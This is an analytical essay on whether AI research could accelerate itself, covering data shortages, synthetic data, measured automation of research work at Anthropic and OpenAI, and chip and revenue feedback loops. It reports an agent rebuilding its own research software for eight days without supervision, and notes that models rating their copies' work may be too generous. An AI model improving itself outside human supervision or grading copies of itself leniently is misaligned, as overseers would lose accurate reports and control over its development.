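In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the useful stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate counts only text good enough for training and allows for using the same text several times. They projected that language models would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

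The date when the text runs out depends on how developers train their models. With a fixed amount of compute, a model performs best if it is trained on about 20 tokens of text for each of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). At that ratio, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a model with 15 trillion parameters. But many developers train smaller models on more text, because smaller models cost less to run. Villalobos and colleagues expected the stock to run out by 2027 if developers used five times as many tokens per parameter, and by 2025 if they used a hundred times as many.

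The 2022 version of the projection had high-quality text running out by 2024. The team moved the date later after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can work better than collections of books and papers, and that models can train on the same text several times with little loss.

More recent authors still expect text to become scarce. Chan and colleagues warn that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Forethought thinks the shortage already held back progress in 2025, but that reinforcement learning and other new methods kept up the overall pace.

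A software-driven takeoff depends less on the supply of text. If the stock of chips is fixed, training runs stop growing, so a company doesn't need more text each year. It can also reuse the same text in every experiment. Forethought points out that forecasts of such a takeoff extrapolate software improvements, which achieve the same capabilities with less compute and data. Cunningham and colleagues cite a stronger claim from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, that most algorithmic progress has the same effect as adding data. If so, better algorithms would relieve the shortage.

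### How much past progress came from better data?

These replies are weaker if much of what researchers call algorithmic progress came from better training data, which raises measured algorithmic efficiency just as better algorithms do.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that most of what is called algorithmic progress comes from better data. He writes that Qwen3 (2025) and Llama 2 (2023) have almost identical designs and training methods, yet Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to data that is more plentiful and much closer to the tasks people test. Millidge relies on his experience in the field and presents no detailed evidence, but he suggests testing the claim by training an old and a new design on both old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from.

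*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a small experiment of this kind. The researchers chose one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models with different combinations of recipe and text, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Six years of better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for six years of better recipes.

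The article's figure for the combined improvement is 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. That is not much more than the gain from data alone, and less than the roughly 44-fold improvement that would have resulted if the two gains had simply multiplied.

The largest runs in the experiment used 10^19 calculations. Villalobos and colleagues expected the largest real training runs to use five billion times as many by 2028. The article reporting the experiment gives two reasons why its results may not hold at that scale. Small models have little capacity, so they gain a lot from carefully chosen text, whereas large ones may learn more from a bigger and messier collection. Many improvements in model design also mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which a test on small models cannot show.

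Gundlach and colleagues instead attribute most past progress to a few methods that bring larger gains in larger training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers both explanations plausible and notes that earlier research mostly left both out. If either is right, the published estimates of r, the return to research, are a poor guide to a takeoff with a fixed supply of chips.

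It is unclear whether the gains from data can continue. Most of the text collections in the experiment were selections from the same archive of the web, and the gains from choosing better pages from it are limited. Cunningham and colleagues also regard this kind of filtering as a one-time boost. They think companies could more easily expand the data used after pre-training, and that AI could take over much of the work of producing it. Automation could also speed up filtering, at least for a while. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a comment by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI systems could improve text collections by training models on different selections and comparing the results.

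### Data that AI systems can make themselves

AI systems can already produce useful training data in fields where checking an answer is easier than finding it. If a model solves a hard mathematics problem in 5 per cent of its attempts, a company that runs 100 attempts gets about five correct solutions that no person had to write. It can then train the model to produce such solutions more often. If the model never succeeds, this method teaches it nothing. Millidge thinks reinforcement learning began to work for language models partly because they had become good enough to succeed some of the time.

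Chan and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as an example of this approach, which has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding. The model does not imitate anyone, so it can surpass the people who set its tasks. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, mastered chess in four hours of training.

Much of AI research suits this method. An AI agent can change a training program, run it and measure whether it reaches the same result faster. If automated researchers keep failing at some task, the company can study their failures, since the work takes place on its own computers. It can then have other AI systems write demonstrations, tests and environments for that task. But each check uses compute, so if researchers need large training runs to learn whether an idea works, a shortage of chips also limits the supply of this data.

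People still do much of the work of building environments. According to Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), the environment maker Mechanize describes each one as a week's work by an engineer to correct a single weakness in a leading model. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several AI developers, told Transformer that human expertise heavily limits production (*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, July 2026). He said his company needs experts in attacking AI systems to design tasks that train models to resist such attacks. Few of these experts are available to hire, and he warned that working too quickly would "just produce slop".

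AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, Transformer reports, and by some guesses they also use about 20 per cent of their compute to generate data. These figures show how much the companies value data, but not how soon AI systems could design good environments without human experts.

### Data better than any human expert could provide

Even unlimited help from experts would not be enough once AI systems surpass them. Filtering removes text far below the standard of the best human work, and paid demonstrations add material close to that standard. To improve further, AI systems would have to create better examples than any that exist. One method is to let a model think about a problem for a long time and then train its successor to reach the same answer quickly.

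Forethought expects progress to slow when AI passes this point but to keep accelerating afterwards. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 6, 4.5 and 3.4 months. If the lack of human examples makes each take 50 per cent longer, they take 9, 6.8 and 5.1 months, so each is still faster than the last.

The argument assumes that the delay stays at about 50 per cent. In the Jones equation, a constant delay lowers θ and leaves r unchanged, but a delay that grows as AI improves has the same effect as a higher β. With λ at 1 and r at 1.5, each doubling of efficiency normally takes 79 per cent as long as the one before. If the data problem multiplied the length of the first doubling by 1.3, the second by 1.69 and so on, each would take about 3 per cent longer than the one before, and progress would no longer accelerate.

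In many fields, training data is already approaching the standard of top experts. Forethought suggests that if progress in those fields has not slowed, a shortage of data probably has little effect. But steady progress up to that standard is only weak evidence about what happens beyond it.

New research methods create a further shortage. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that people wrote. If AI researchers invent a replacement, they will have nothing comparable to train their successors on, so those successors may understand the new design less well than the old one. A few AI-written papers would not help much, because current models need to see an idea used in many different ways. Forethought calls the extra effort needed to make up for this a "paradigm tax". A company could generate millions of varied examples, find training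 methods that need less data, or avoid the new design and lose its benefit. Forethought again expects a slower start and no lasting obstacle. Once AI systems can learn a new idea from as few examples as people need, the problem largely disappears.

### Why progress could stay narrow

AI systems could propose a thousand drugs to slow ageing in a day, but it might take 60 years to learn which ones work. Chan and colleagues give biology as an example of a field where progress may depend on feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive than in AI research.

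In many other fields, hardly anyone has recorded the work in a form a model could learn from. Reed observes that the internet contains plenty of advice about most jobs but few step-by-step records of people doing them. He says Claude, Anthropic's model, can write compelling advice about the board game Dominion but is not very good at playing it. Code is an exception to this shortage, because the text of a program is the work itself.

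A manager who launches a product learns from customers' behavior whether it was a good idea. Reed argues, more tentatively, that no simulation can supply this information, because customers reveal their preferences only by making real choices. A company that simulates its customers only tests the product against its own guesses about them. Some of a manager's work, such as drawing up a schedule, is easier to check, so the argument applies mainly to decisions whose results depend on other people.

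AI research could nevertheless accelerate without progress in such fields, because the feedback loop needs only what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities, not the broad ones that raise economic output. Let F be the percentage increase in new algorithmic improvement per month when efficiency rises by one per cent, counting all feedback. Efficiency accelerates if

F > 1

Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on the pass-through, which is the percentage gain in broad capabilities from a one per cent gain in efficiency. If q is the percentage change in the pass-through itself when efficiency rises by one per cent, broad capabilities accelerate only if

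F + q > 1

Suppose F is 1.3, and q is −0.5 because broad capabilities increasingly depend on data the company does not have. After ten doublings of efficiency, efficiency is growing eight times as fast as it was at the start, but broad capabilities are growing only a quarter as fast as they were then.

Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that q is close to zero for AI capabilities in general, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen steadily as training compute has multiplied. If so, the two kinds of capability would accelerate together. But the index combines benchmarks, so it may be a poor guide to skills that are hard to test.

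A narrow acceleration could still reach well beyond AI research. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to include much of mathematics and programming, and perhaps computational chemistry, while progress in messier fields stays slow. It could also spread if a narrow system, while trying to improve its benchmark scores, discovered a way for AI to learn new tasks from very little data.

### Do skills carry over to tasks that are hard to check?

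If training AI on tasks that can be checked automatically also made it better at tasks that can't, its broader capabilities would not lag far behind. A direct test would compare two copies of the same model, one with this extra training and one without, by having experts judge their work on unrelated tasks. Much of the evidence in this debate is less direct.

Reed points to SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix problems in real software projects. The projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept, so automatic checks overstate how useful the models' work is, even in programming. But the finding does not show how much training on such checks improves the parts of the work they don't measure, because it does not compare models with and without that training.

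AI companies pay for training environments and demonstrations one skill at a time, which suggests that skills carry over poorly between fields. This spending would make less sense if practice in a few fields improved all the others. Millidge became slightly more inclined to expect slow progress for this reason. Forethought also calls generalisation from reinforcement learning "fairly limited" so far, even though it expects data shortages to be overcome. However, companies may train models directly on valuable skills because that is the quickest way to make those skills profitable, even if other training would eventually have helped.

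Forethought bases its optimism on learning algorithms, which it distinguishes from the models they produce. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero can master either game. The transformer, which researchers developed for text, also works for images and sound. Automated researchers might therefore find an algorithm that learns as efficiently as people do, test it on digital tasks and then apply it elsewhere. Tom Davidson of Forethought takes human learning as proof that such efficiency is possible. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, far less than the self-driving car company Waymo needed.

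Like AlphaGo Zero, though, AlphaZero had plentiful, reliable feedback, so its success is weak evidence that AI can learn from scarce or misleading feedback. Patel doubts that researchers have made much progress on that problem. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he argues that AI has improved mainly because developers added more and better data, and that it is unclear whether models now learn much more from each example.

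Reed objects that efficient learning does not help if there is no relevant data, and that researchers cannot tell which learning algorithm is best for real jobs without testing them on those jobs. Forethought replies that AI companies will have some real-world tasks for testing. A company could develop an algorithm using data from 20 occupations and see how quickly it learns another 20. This would show how much data the company needed to collect for other jobs, though it would not supply that data.

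Forethought thinks collection could take a few months, since an efficient learner could use the same messy information that people learn from. Reed expects it to take much longer. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, developers would need months of recordings before they could begin. He expects their first attempt to fail, and says they would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. He thinks such delays could add several years to a takeoff.

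## Which parts of AI research still depend on people?

People at AI companies still choose what to research, judge which results to trust and decide which ideas to test in a large training run. AI systems write most of the code and do much of the experimental work. The share of the work done by people has been shrinking quickly, but most of the evidence for this comes from the companies themselves and covers few of the hardest decisions.

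### How much of the work AI leads

Epoch AI's scale for how much of a task AI does runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3 ("collaborates"), AI does large parts of the task under close human direction. At AL4 ("leads"), it does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. An AL5 system would find a problem, decide what work was needed, develop and test a solution, and put it into use.

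Anthropic uses this scale in an index of its own research, which it introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and no area Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

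The index covers 378 task categories. Anthropic's models made the ratings from internal work records, including Slack messages. The records may leave out much of what people contributed, such as a senior researcher talking a colleague out of a bad idea. A model might also be too generous in judging work by another copy of itself.

Even if the figure of 26 per cent were accurate, it would not mean that a quarter of the human work had disappeared. If a task that used to take a person eight hours is now led by AI and needs one hour of supervision, an eighth of the human work on it remains. The figure therefore cannot be used as the automated share in Amdahl's law.

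### Writing and reviewing code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The figure is based on lines of production code that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative, because its tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines are also machine-generated. Its leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more, including scripts and experimental code.

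The share of code that Claude writes doesn't measure how much of the difficult work it does, because a researcher might spend a day deciding on a ten-line change to a training method while Claude writes thousands of lines of routine tests. Many Anthropic employees think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026, though not all employees agree.

People at Anthropic now struggle to review code as fast as Claude produces it, and the company calls human review a new bottleneck. It now has Claude check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. When Anthropic tested this on past changes, the automated check would have caught about a third of the bugs that engineers had missed and that led to incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website.

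### Running experiments and fixing what breaks

AI systems do especially well at experiments with a fixed goal and a quick score. Anthropic gives each new model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast, compared with about three times for Claude Opus 4 a year earlier. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result does not mean that real training would become 52 times as fast.

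Claude can also find faults in much larger systems. After a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an Anthropic engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little other information. Claude tested one setting after another and found the debugging option responsible in about two hours. Anthropic says this work would normally take two to three days. In a similar change at OpenAI, researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and one team has stopped holding help sessions.

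Longer tasks still often need human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours. A person intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully. The share completed without help is lower still when failed tasks are included. If agents succeeded at 80 per cent of the tasks, for example, they completed fewer than 40 per cent without help. The figure does not show how much time people spent helping, because it counts a one-line correction the same as an hour of guidance.

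OpenAI nevertheless announced in the same publication that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system could meet this definition even if people had to intervene frequently.

Some debugging still depends on people. OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 generation of models in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

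### Designing experiments

In April 2026, Anthropic published results from a project in which AI agents designed every experiment to study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. On the project's scale, zero is the weak supervisor's performance alone, and 100 per cent is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in roughly a week. The agents reached 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

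People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules for this project. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A researcher who wants to improve the next model needs to know whether a method that scores well on a small problem will also work at full scale, and the project's scoring rules did not measure that.

As another example, Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops usually have a lower standard than the main conference. The result shows that AI can carry a small project from idea to paper, but it doesn't show that the idea was important.

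### Research taste

Anthropic believes people are still better than AI at research taste, which includes recognising dead ends and knowing which results to trust. The company has tried to measure one part of this skill.

The company looked at sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments when a researcher went in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. Each model saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. Mythos Preview won 64 per cent of these comparisons in April 2026.

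With 129 moments, sampling error alone could move that figure by about eight percentage points in either direction. A bigger problem is that the test uses only moments when the researcher chose badly. Anthropic ran a second test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

The two results together suggest that the models are still worse than researchers at ordinary decisions. If one in ten of a researcher's decisions resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second, a model with these scores would suggest the better step about 24 per cent of the time. It could still be useful as a second opinion if someone had the taste to tell its good suggestions from its bad ones.

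Choosing the next step in a debugging session is much easier to learn than choosing what a team should work on for the next three months. A researcher who is debugging usually finds out within hours whether a step helped. A team leader may wait months to see how a project turned out, and may never learn whether another project would have gone better.

Anthropic studied people who use Claude Code, its programming tool, and found that agents do more high-quality work for users who understand the subject better. The study covers users in general, so the pattern may be different among AI researchers.

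### Setting priorities and scaling up

OpenAI has sorted its agents' work into six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January 2026, the agents mostly produced code. By August, researchers were using them more for every kind of work, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' text.

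That share could be misleading, because a decision takes few words. An agent that wrote 10,000 lines of code and one sentence about which design to scale up would have done almost no planning by this measure, even if everyone followed its advice. Clearer evidence comes from OpenAI, which says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

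People may keep some of these decisions even if AI becomes better at them. OpenAI says that by March 2028 it hopes to have an automated researcher that works under human supervision. If a company required a person to approve every large training run, its research would always include a human step, however good its AI systems were. But a one-day approval before a three-month run would hardly slow the work.

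### What happened when outsiders tested the agents

Most of this evidence comes from companies testing their own models. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published an independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The team repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

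The test is closer to real research than a speed competition, because no program could score the answer. The agents also could not have seen the finished papers during training. The test supports the view that AI can now do the engineering for a research project, but that experts would still not accept the results.

Two papers are a small sample, though. Agents that satisfied the researchers half the time would still fail both tests one time in four. The researchers may also have preferred answers that resembled their own. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) notes that they disclosed their earlier doubts about imminent recursive self-improvement and conceded that there is no "unbiased" way to run such tests.

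The company Weco has made a stronger claim. In a post of 14 July 2026, mentioned in MINT, it described an agent that spent eight days rebuilding its own research software without supervision. Weco called this the first experimental evidence of consistent recursive self-improvement. Rebuilding the software around a model is a narrower task than answering an open research question, so Weco's result and that of Kirgis and colleagues can both be right.

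### Lambert's three frictions

Nathan Lambert expects people to remain important because progress in AI depends on more than the tasks that agents do well. In Interconnects, he names three sources of friction that he expects will prevent a fast takeoff.

One limit is that the research agents can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but improving it does not always make the model more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together without making anything else worse. Lambert estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty of post-training, the stage that follows pre-training, comes from gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance.

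He compares the current excitement with the enthusiasm for "AutoML" during his doctorate, when researchers hoped that software would find better model designs automatically. AutoML never changed his job. The comparison is weak, because AutoML searched among options that people had specified, whereas today's agents can write new programs and investigate why those programs fail. The test by Kirgis and colleagues is better evidence for his point, because the agents failed to satisfy the authors.

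Lambert's second friction is that extra agents add less and less. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents at once. Some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. He expects AI systems that manage other agents to have the same problem. Copies of one model also tend to produce the same ideas. If each agent independently has a 10 per cent chance of finding a certain solution, the chance that at least one of 40 agents finds it is 98.5 per cent, so another 360 agents add almost nothing. Adding agents doesn't help at all if the model can never produce the solution.

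Companies already run agents on a large scale. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labour, whereas before June the agents had worked fewer hours than the people. Mint reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. These figures show that researchers find more agents worth paying for, but they don't measure how much the added agents contributed.

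The third friction is organisational. Research leaders decide who gets computing power, and Lambert doubts that they would let AI systems spend billions of dollars on experiments without human involvement. He does not consider this a large obstacle, but he expects it to last even as models improve.

Lambert accepts that AI will automate engineering and then much of routine model research, but he doesn't expect it to produce the next big change of method, such as a way for models to keep learning while in use. Anthropic replies that such ideas come years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. But the history is disputed, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right that most of the gains came from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, a few rare ideas have mattered a great deal.

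Anthropic also argues that AI progress would still accelerate if Claude never developed good taste, because people could concentrate on choosing directions, which is a small share of the work. It calls this a "compounding acceleration", but if that share stopped shrinking, progress would speed up only once, by a large but limited amount.

### When the easy gains run out

Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model gives another reason early results might not last. In the model, improvements are like apples on a tree, and AI systems that cannot yet do all of the research can reach only some of them.

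Suppose a training program has 1,000 possible improvements, and today's agents can find 300 of them without help. A large group of agents might find all 300 in a week, work that would have taken people a year. The agents would then be stuck until people found some of the other 700 or a more capable model arrived. Anyone who extrapolated from that first week would greatly overestimate how long the progress could continue.

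The model fits METR's NanoGPT test, in which the agents' progress levelled off much sooner than human researchers' did. It is also a reason to be cautious about the 52-fold speed-up, since a program that nobody has optimised has many easy improvements left to make.

If research works this way, people contribute most where agents have run out of ideas, and running more copies of the same model does little to replace those people. A better model could start a new burst of progress by finding ideas that current agents can't reach. A plateau among today's agents is therefore weak evidence about what would happen after full automation.

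### How quickly the human part is shrinking

Many of the tasks that seemed to need people a year or two ago no longer do. Anthropic has published several measures of the change:

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | What made the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of production code | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80 per cent, May 2026 | Software that traces lines of code |
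| Research and development work that Claude leads | Under 1 per cent, February 2026 | 26 per cent, August 2026 | Anthropic's models |
| Success on the most open-ended programming tasks | About 26 per cent, late 2025 | 76 per cent, May 2026 | A Claude model |
| Better next step, when the researcher had chosen badly | 51 per cent, November 2025 | 64 per cent, April 2026 | A Claude model |

Anthropic suggests that AI systems may eventually acquire taste, just as they learned to explain jokes and solve linguistic riddles. Chan and colleagues also expect rapid automation, because AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and because AI companies have a strong incentive to automate it and unmatched data on how they do it. Under some extrapolations that Chan and colleagues call tentative, AI systems would be completing months-long research projects by mid-2028.

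The trends are strong evidence that people will do a shrinking share of programming and routine experiments, but weaker evidence about research taste. The measure closest to taste covers only small decisions, and it rose by 13 percentage points in five months, much more slowly than the others. There is no trend in full autonomy (AL5) to extrapolate, because Claude had not reached that level in any area.

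A rapid rise in the share of tasks that meet the AL4 standard can also exaggerate how much Claude has improved. If most tasks were just short of the standard in February, a modest improvement could have moved many of them past it at once, and the remaining tasks would be the harder ones. Relatedly, OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of its researchers' effort as automation proceeds.

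### Which tasks could remain bottlenecks?

A task that slows research down today may not do so for long. Code review is a bottleneck at Anthropic now, but bugs eventually cause visible failures, and a company can use records of those failures to train better reviewers. Most debugging can also be tested by checking whether the program works afterwards, so even the hard debugging tasks that GPT-6 fails are unlikely to be a lasting bottleneck.

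Choosing research directions may still depend on people. A company may need months and a large training run to find out whether it backed the right idea, so it collects few examples for an AI system to learn from. If its leaders make ten such choices a year, it will have only 100 examples after a decade, and none will show what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

Judging whether a promising result will hold at full scale also still depends on people. Anthropic's agents reached 97 per cent on their research problem with a method that did not transfer cleanly to production models, and only an expensive test could have shown whether it would. This judgement matters most when chips are scarce, because a company that can't try every plausible idea at a large scale has to choose which ones to test.

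The decision to commit those chips will probably be the last part of the research that people hand over to AI, because companies and governments may insist that a person make it. It is less likely to slow research, unless the people in charge take weeks to decide or first want to understand everything the AI systems have done.

OpenAI and Anthropic both report that people still do this work, and the independent test by Kirgis and colleagues suggests the same. Whether the work will still need people in a few years is much less certain. AI systems could learn better judgement from the many small decisions they now make, or they could make good judgement less valuable by finding new ways to test ideas.

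Outsiders have trouble checking how much AI research still depends on people. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company's survey on staff use of its model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions. METR later received extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR says much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

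Companies could publish some useful figures without revealing many secrets. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the share of technical advances that AI systems produce, which would be more informative than the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic could also repeat its next-step test with randomly chosen decisions and human judges who do not know which suggestion came from Claude. If the models matched researchers on ordinary decisions as well as bad ones, it would be much harder to argue that taste is a lasting bottleneck.

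## Could AI-driven growth in chips and investment relieve the bottlenecks?

More chips and investment could ease a shortage of computing power and keep AI progress accelerating even where better software alone would not. But they would take effect much more slowly than software, because companies first have to build chip plants, power supplies and data centres. Spending on AI also can't outgrow the economy for long unless AI makes the whole economy grow faster.

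Two more feedback loops become possible once the stock of chips can grow. In the hardware loop, AI helps engineers design better chips and make more of them, and the extra computing power runs more AI researchers and experiments. Chan and colleagues note that AI already helps with chip design and could also automate chip production by speeding up robotics. In the economic loop, more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for chips, data and staff.

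### How two weak loops can reinforce each other

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modelled both loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. In their model, research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive (faster than exponential) if these two feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns.

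The table gives a hypothetical example with two sectors. It shows the percentage increase in new improvement per month when one sector becomes one per cent more efficient.

| | Software one per cent better | Hardware one per cent better |
|---|---|---|
| New software improvement per month | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| New hardware improvement per month | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Neither sector can sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.8 and 0.7 are both below one.

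Suppose software improves by 4 per cent and hardware by 3 per cent. The amount software improves each month then rises by 0.8 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.4 per cent, and the amount hardware improves each month rises by 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.3 per cent. Each increase is 1.1 times the gain in the same technology, so both growth rates rise.

The figure of 1.1 is the table's dominant eigenvalue, the largest factor by which the table can multiply a pair of gains without changing their proportions. Cunningham and colleagues give Davidson and colleagues' general rule that, for any number of sectors, acceleration is self-sustaining if the dominant eigenvalue is above one.

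If software in this example starts out growing 1.4 times as fast as hardware, both are growing 22 per cent faster than at the start by the time software is ten times as efficient and hardware about five times. If hardware had not improved, software's growth rate would have fallen by 37 per cent by the time software was ten times as efficient. The result depends on how strongly the sectors affect each other. If each cross effect were only 0.2, the eigenvalue would be about 0.96 and progress would gradually slow.

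The rule is simpler when AI systems do all the research in both sectors. A company that spends a constant amount on chips can run twice as many AI researchers when either software or hardware becomes twice as efficient. If both sectors also follow the Jones equation, the eigenvalue is above one whenever their returns to research, r, add up to more than one. An r of 0.8 for software would be too low on its own, but an r of 0.3 for hardware would bring the total to 1.1.

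### How much automation would hardware need?

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. Fully automating software research and automating just 5 per cent of research in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. A singularity here means growth to infinity in finite time, so the result is better read as a sign of how quickly growth could accelerate in the model than as a forecast.

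Such a small amount of automation can matter because chips have improved so much per unit of research. Davidson earlier estimated an r of about five for the graphics chips used in AI. If one per cent more AI labour raises hardware research effort by 0.05 per cent, hardware adds 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 to the sum of returns, raising it from 0.8 for software alone to 1.05. The true contribution would be smaller, because the return to labour alone is below five.

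The calculation also assumes that AI labour stays useful as it becomes abundant. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, is 1, each thousandfold increase in AI labour raises hardware research effort by about 41 per cent. If σ is 0.5 and the automated share stays at 5 per cent, hardware research can never exceed the output of its human staff by more than about 11 per cent, so the hardware loop stops contributing almost immediately.

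Davidson and colleagues find that their result still holds with bottlenecks of this kind if tasks are automated fast enough. Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion for software alone. That speed may be harder to achieve for hardware, because much of the work involves machines and materials. An AI system that designs a better circuit cannot find out how many working chips a plant will produce from the design until the plant makes them.

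### What revenue can and cannot buy

Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for acceleration that includes the economic loop. With some of their terms combined, it is

s + y(t + n) > 1

Here, s is the strength of the software loop after allowing for diminishing returns, and y is the percentage rise in revenue from a one per cent gain in capability. The term t is the percentage gain in capability from one per cent more training compute and data, and n is the eventual percentage gain in capability from one per cent more compute for experiments and AI researchers. The condition assumes that spending on each input rises in proportion to revenue.

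If s is 0.6, the software loop can't sustain itself. But if y is 0.5, t is 0.5 and n is 0.4, the economic loop adds 0.45, bringing the total to 1.05, which is enough for acceleration. Even without better algorithms, revenue could in principle sustain an acceleration if each gain in capability brought in enough money to buy the training compute and data needed for a larger gain.

The same equations can describe one company or the whole economy, but one company can sustain the loop more easily. A company whose revenue doubles can buy twice as many chips at roughly the going price. If every AI company's revenue doubles, they bid against each other, and until manufacturers expand production, they end up with the same total number of chips at a higher price.

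Money can also ease a shortage of data. Companies can pay experts to build more training environments, and customers who use a product generate records of real work that its developer could not have written. Technologik's sceptical essay *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* treats this data as one of the main reasons companies need to deploy their models widely. Hiring more good researchers helps with tasks that still depend on human judgement, but if companies are competing for the same few hundred people, higher pay mostly moves them between companies.

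AI companies capture only part of the value their products create, which weakens the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 study estimating that the benefit people get from AI chatbots is much larger than the revenue companies earn from them. Even so, revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year, and faster at some, including Anthropic. Outside investors still fund most of their spending, so what the companies can buy depends on what investors expect AI to earn later.

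### How long each loop takes

The hardware loop is much slower than the software loop because it depends on manufacturing and construction. If a new chip plant takes three years to build and software efficiency doubles every six months, software becomes 64 times as efficient before the plant makes its first chip. A burst of software progress could therefore end before it led to any new hardware.

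Chips ordered before a takeoff began would still arrive while it was under way. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, which matters most if experimental compute is the tightest limit. If research effort can grow only as fast as the chip stock, growth in algorithmic efficiency would settle at about 3.3-fold a year for r = 1 and about sixfold for r = 1.5. Progress would then be rapid but steady, and it would keep accelerating only if the chip stock's growth rate also kept rising.

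More chips might not allow more useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu consider it possible that experiments have to grow in size along with frontier training runs. If so, a company can run more experiments only by growing its training runs more slowly than its stock of chips.

Recent growth in computing power may be hard to maintain. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (November 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that training compute doubles every six months, or about a thousandfold in five years. The essay warns that exponential growth in inputs quickly becomes impossible to sustain, although investment was not slowing when the essay was published. In Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, a discussion of long-range forecasts, one speaker expected the growth rate, then about fivefold a year, to slow within two years and suspected that it already had.

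A slowdown in outside investment would matter even if the software loop were strong, because current progress depends on both investment and software. If software and training compute each improve threefold a year, their product, called effective compute, grows ninefold. If training compute stopped growing, software would have to improve ninefold a year to maintain that pace.

### Can spending outgrow the economy?

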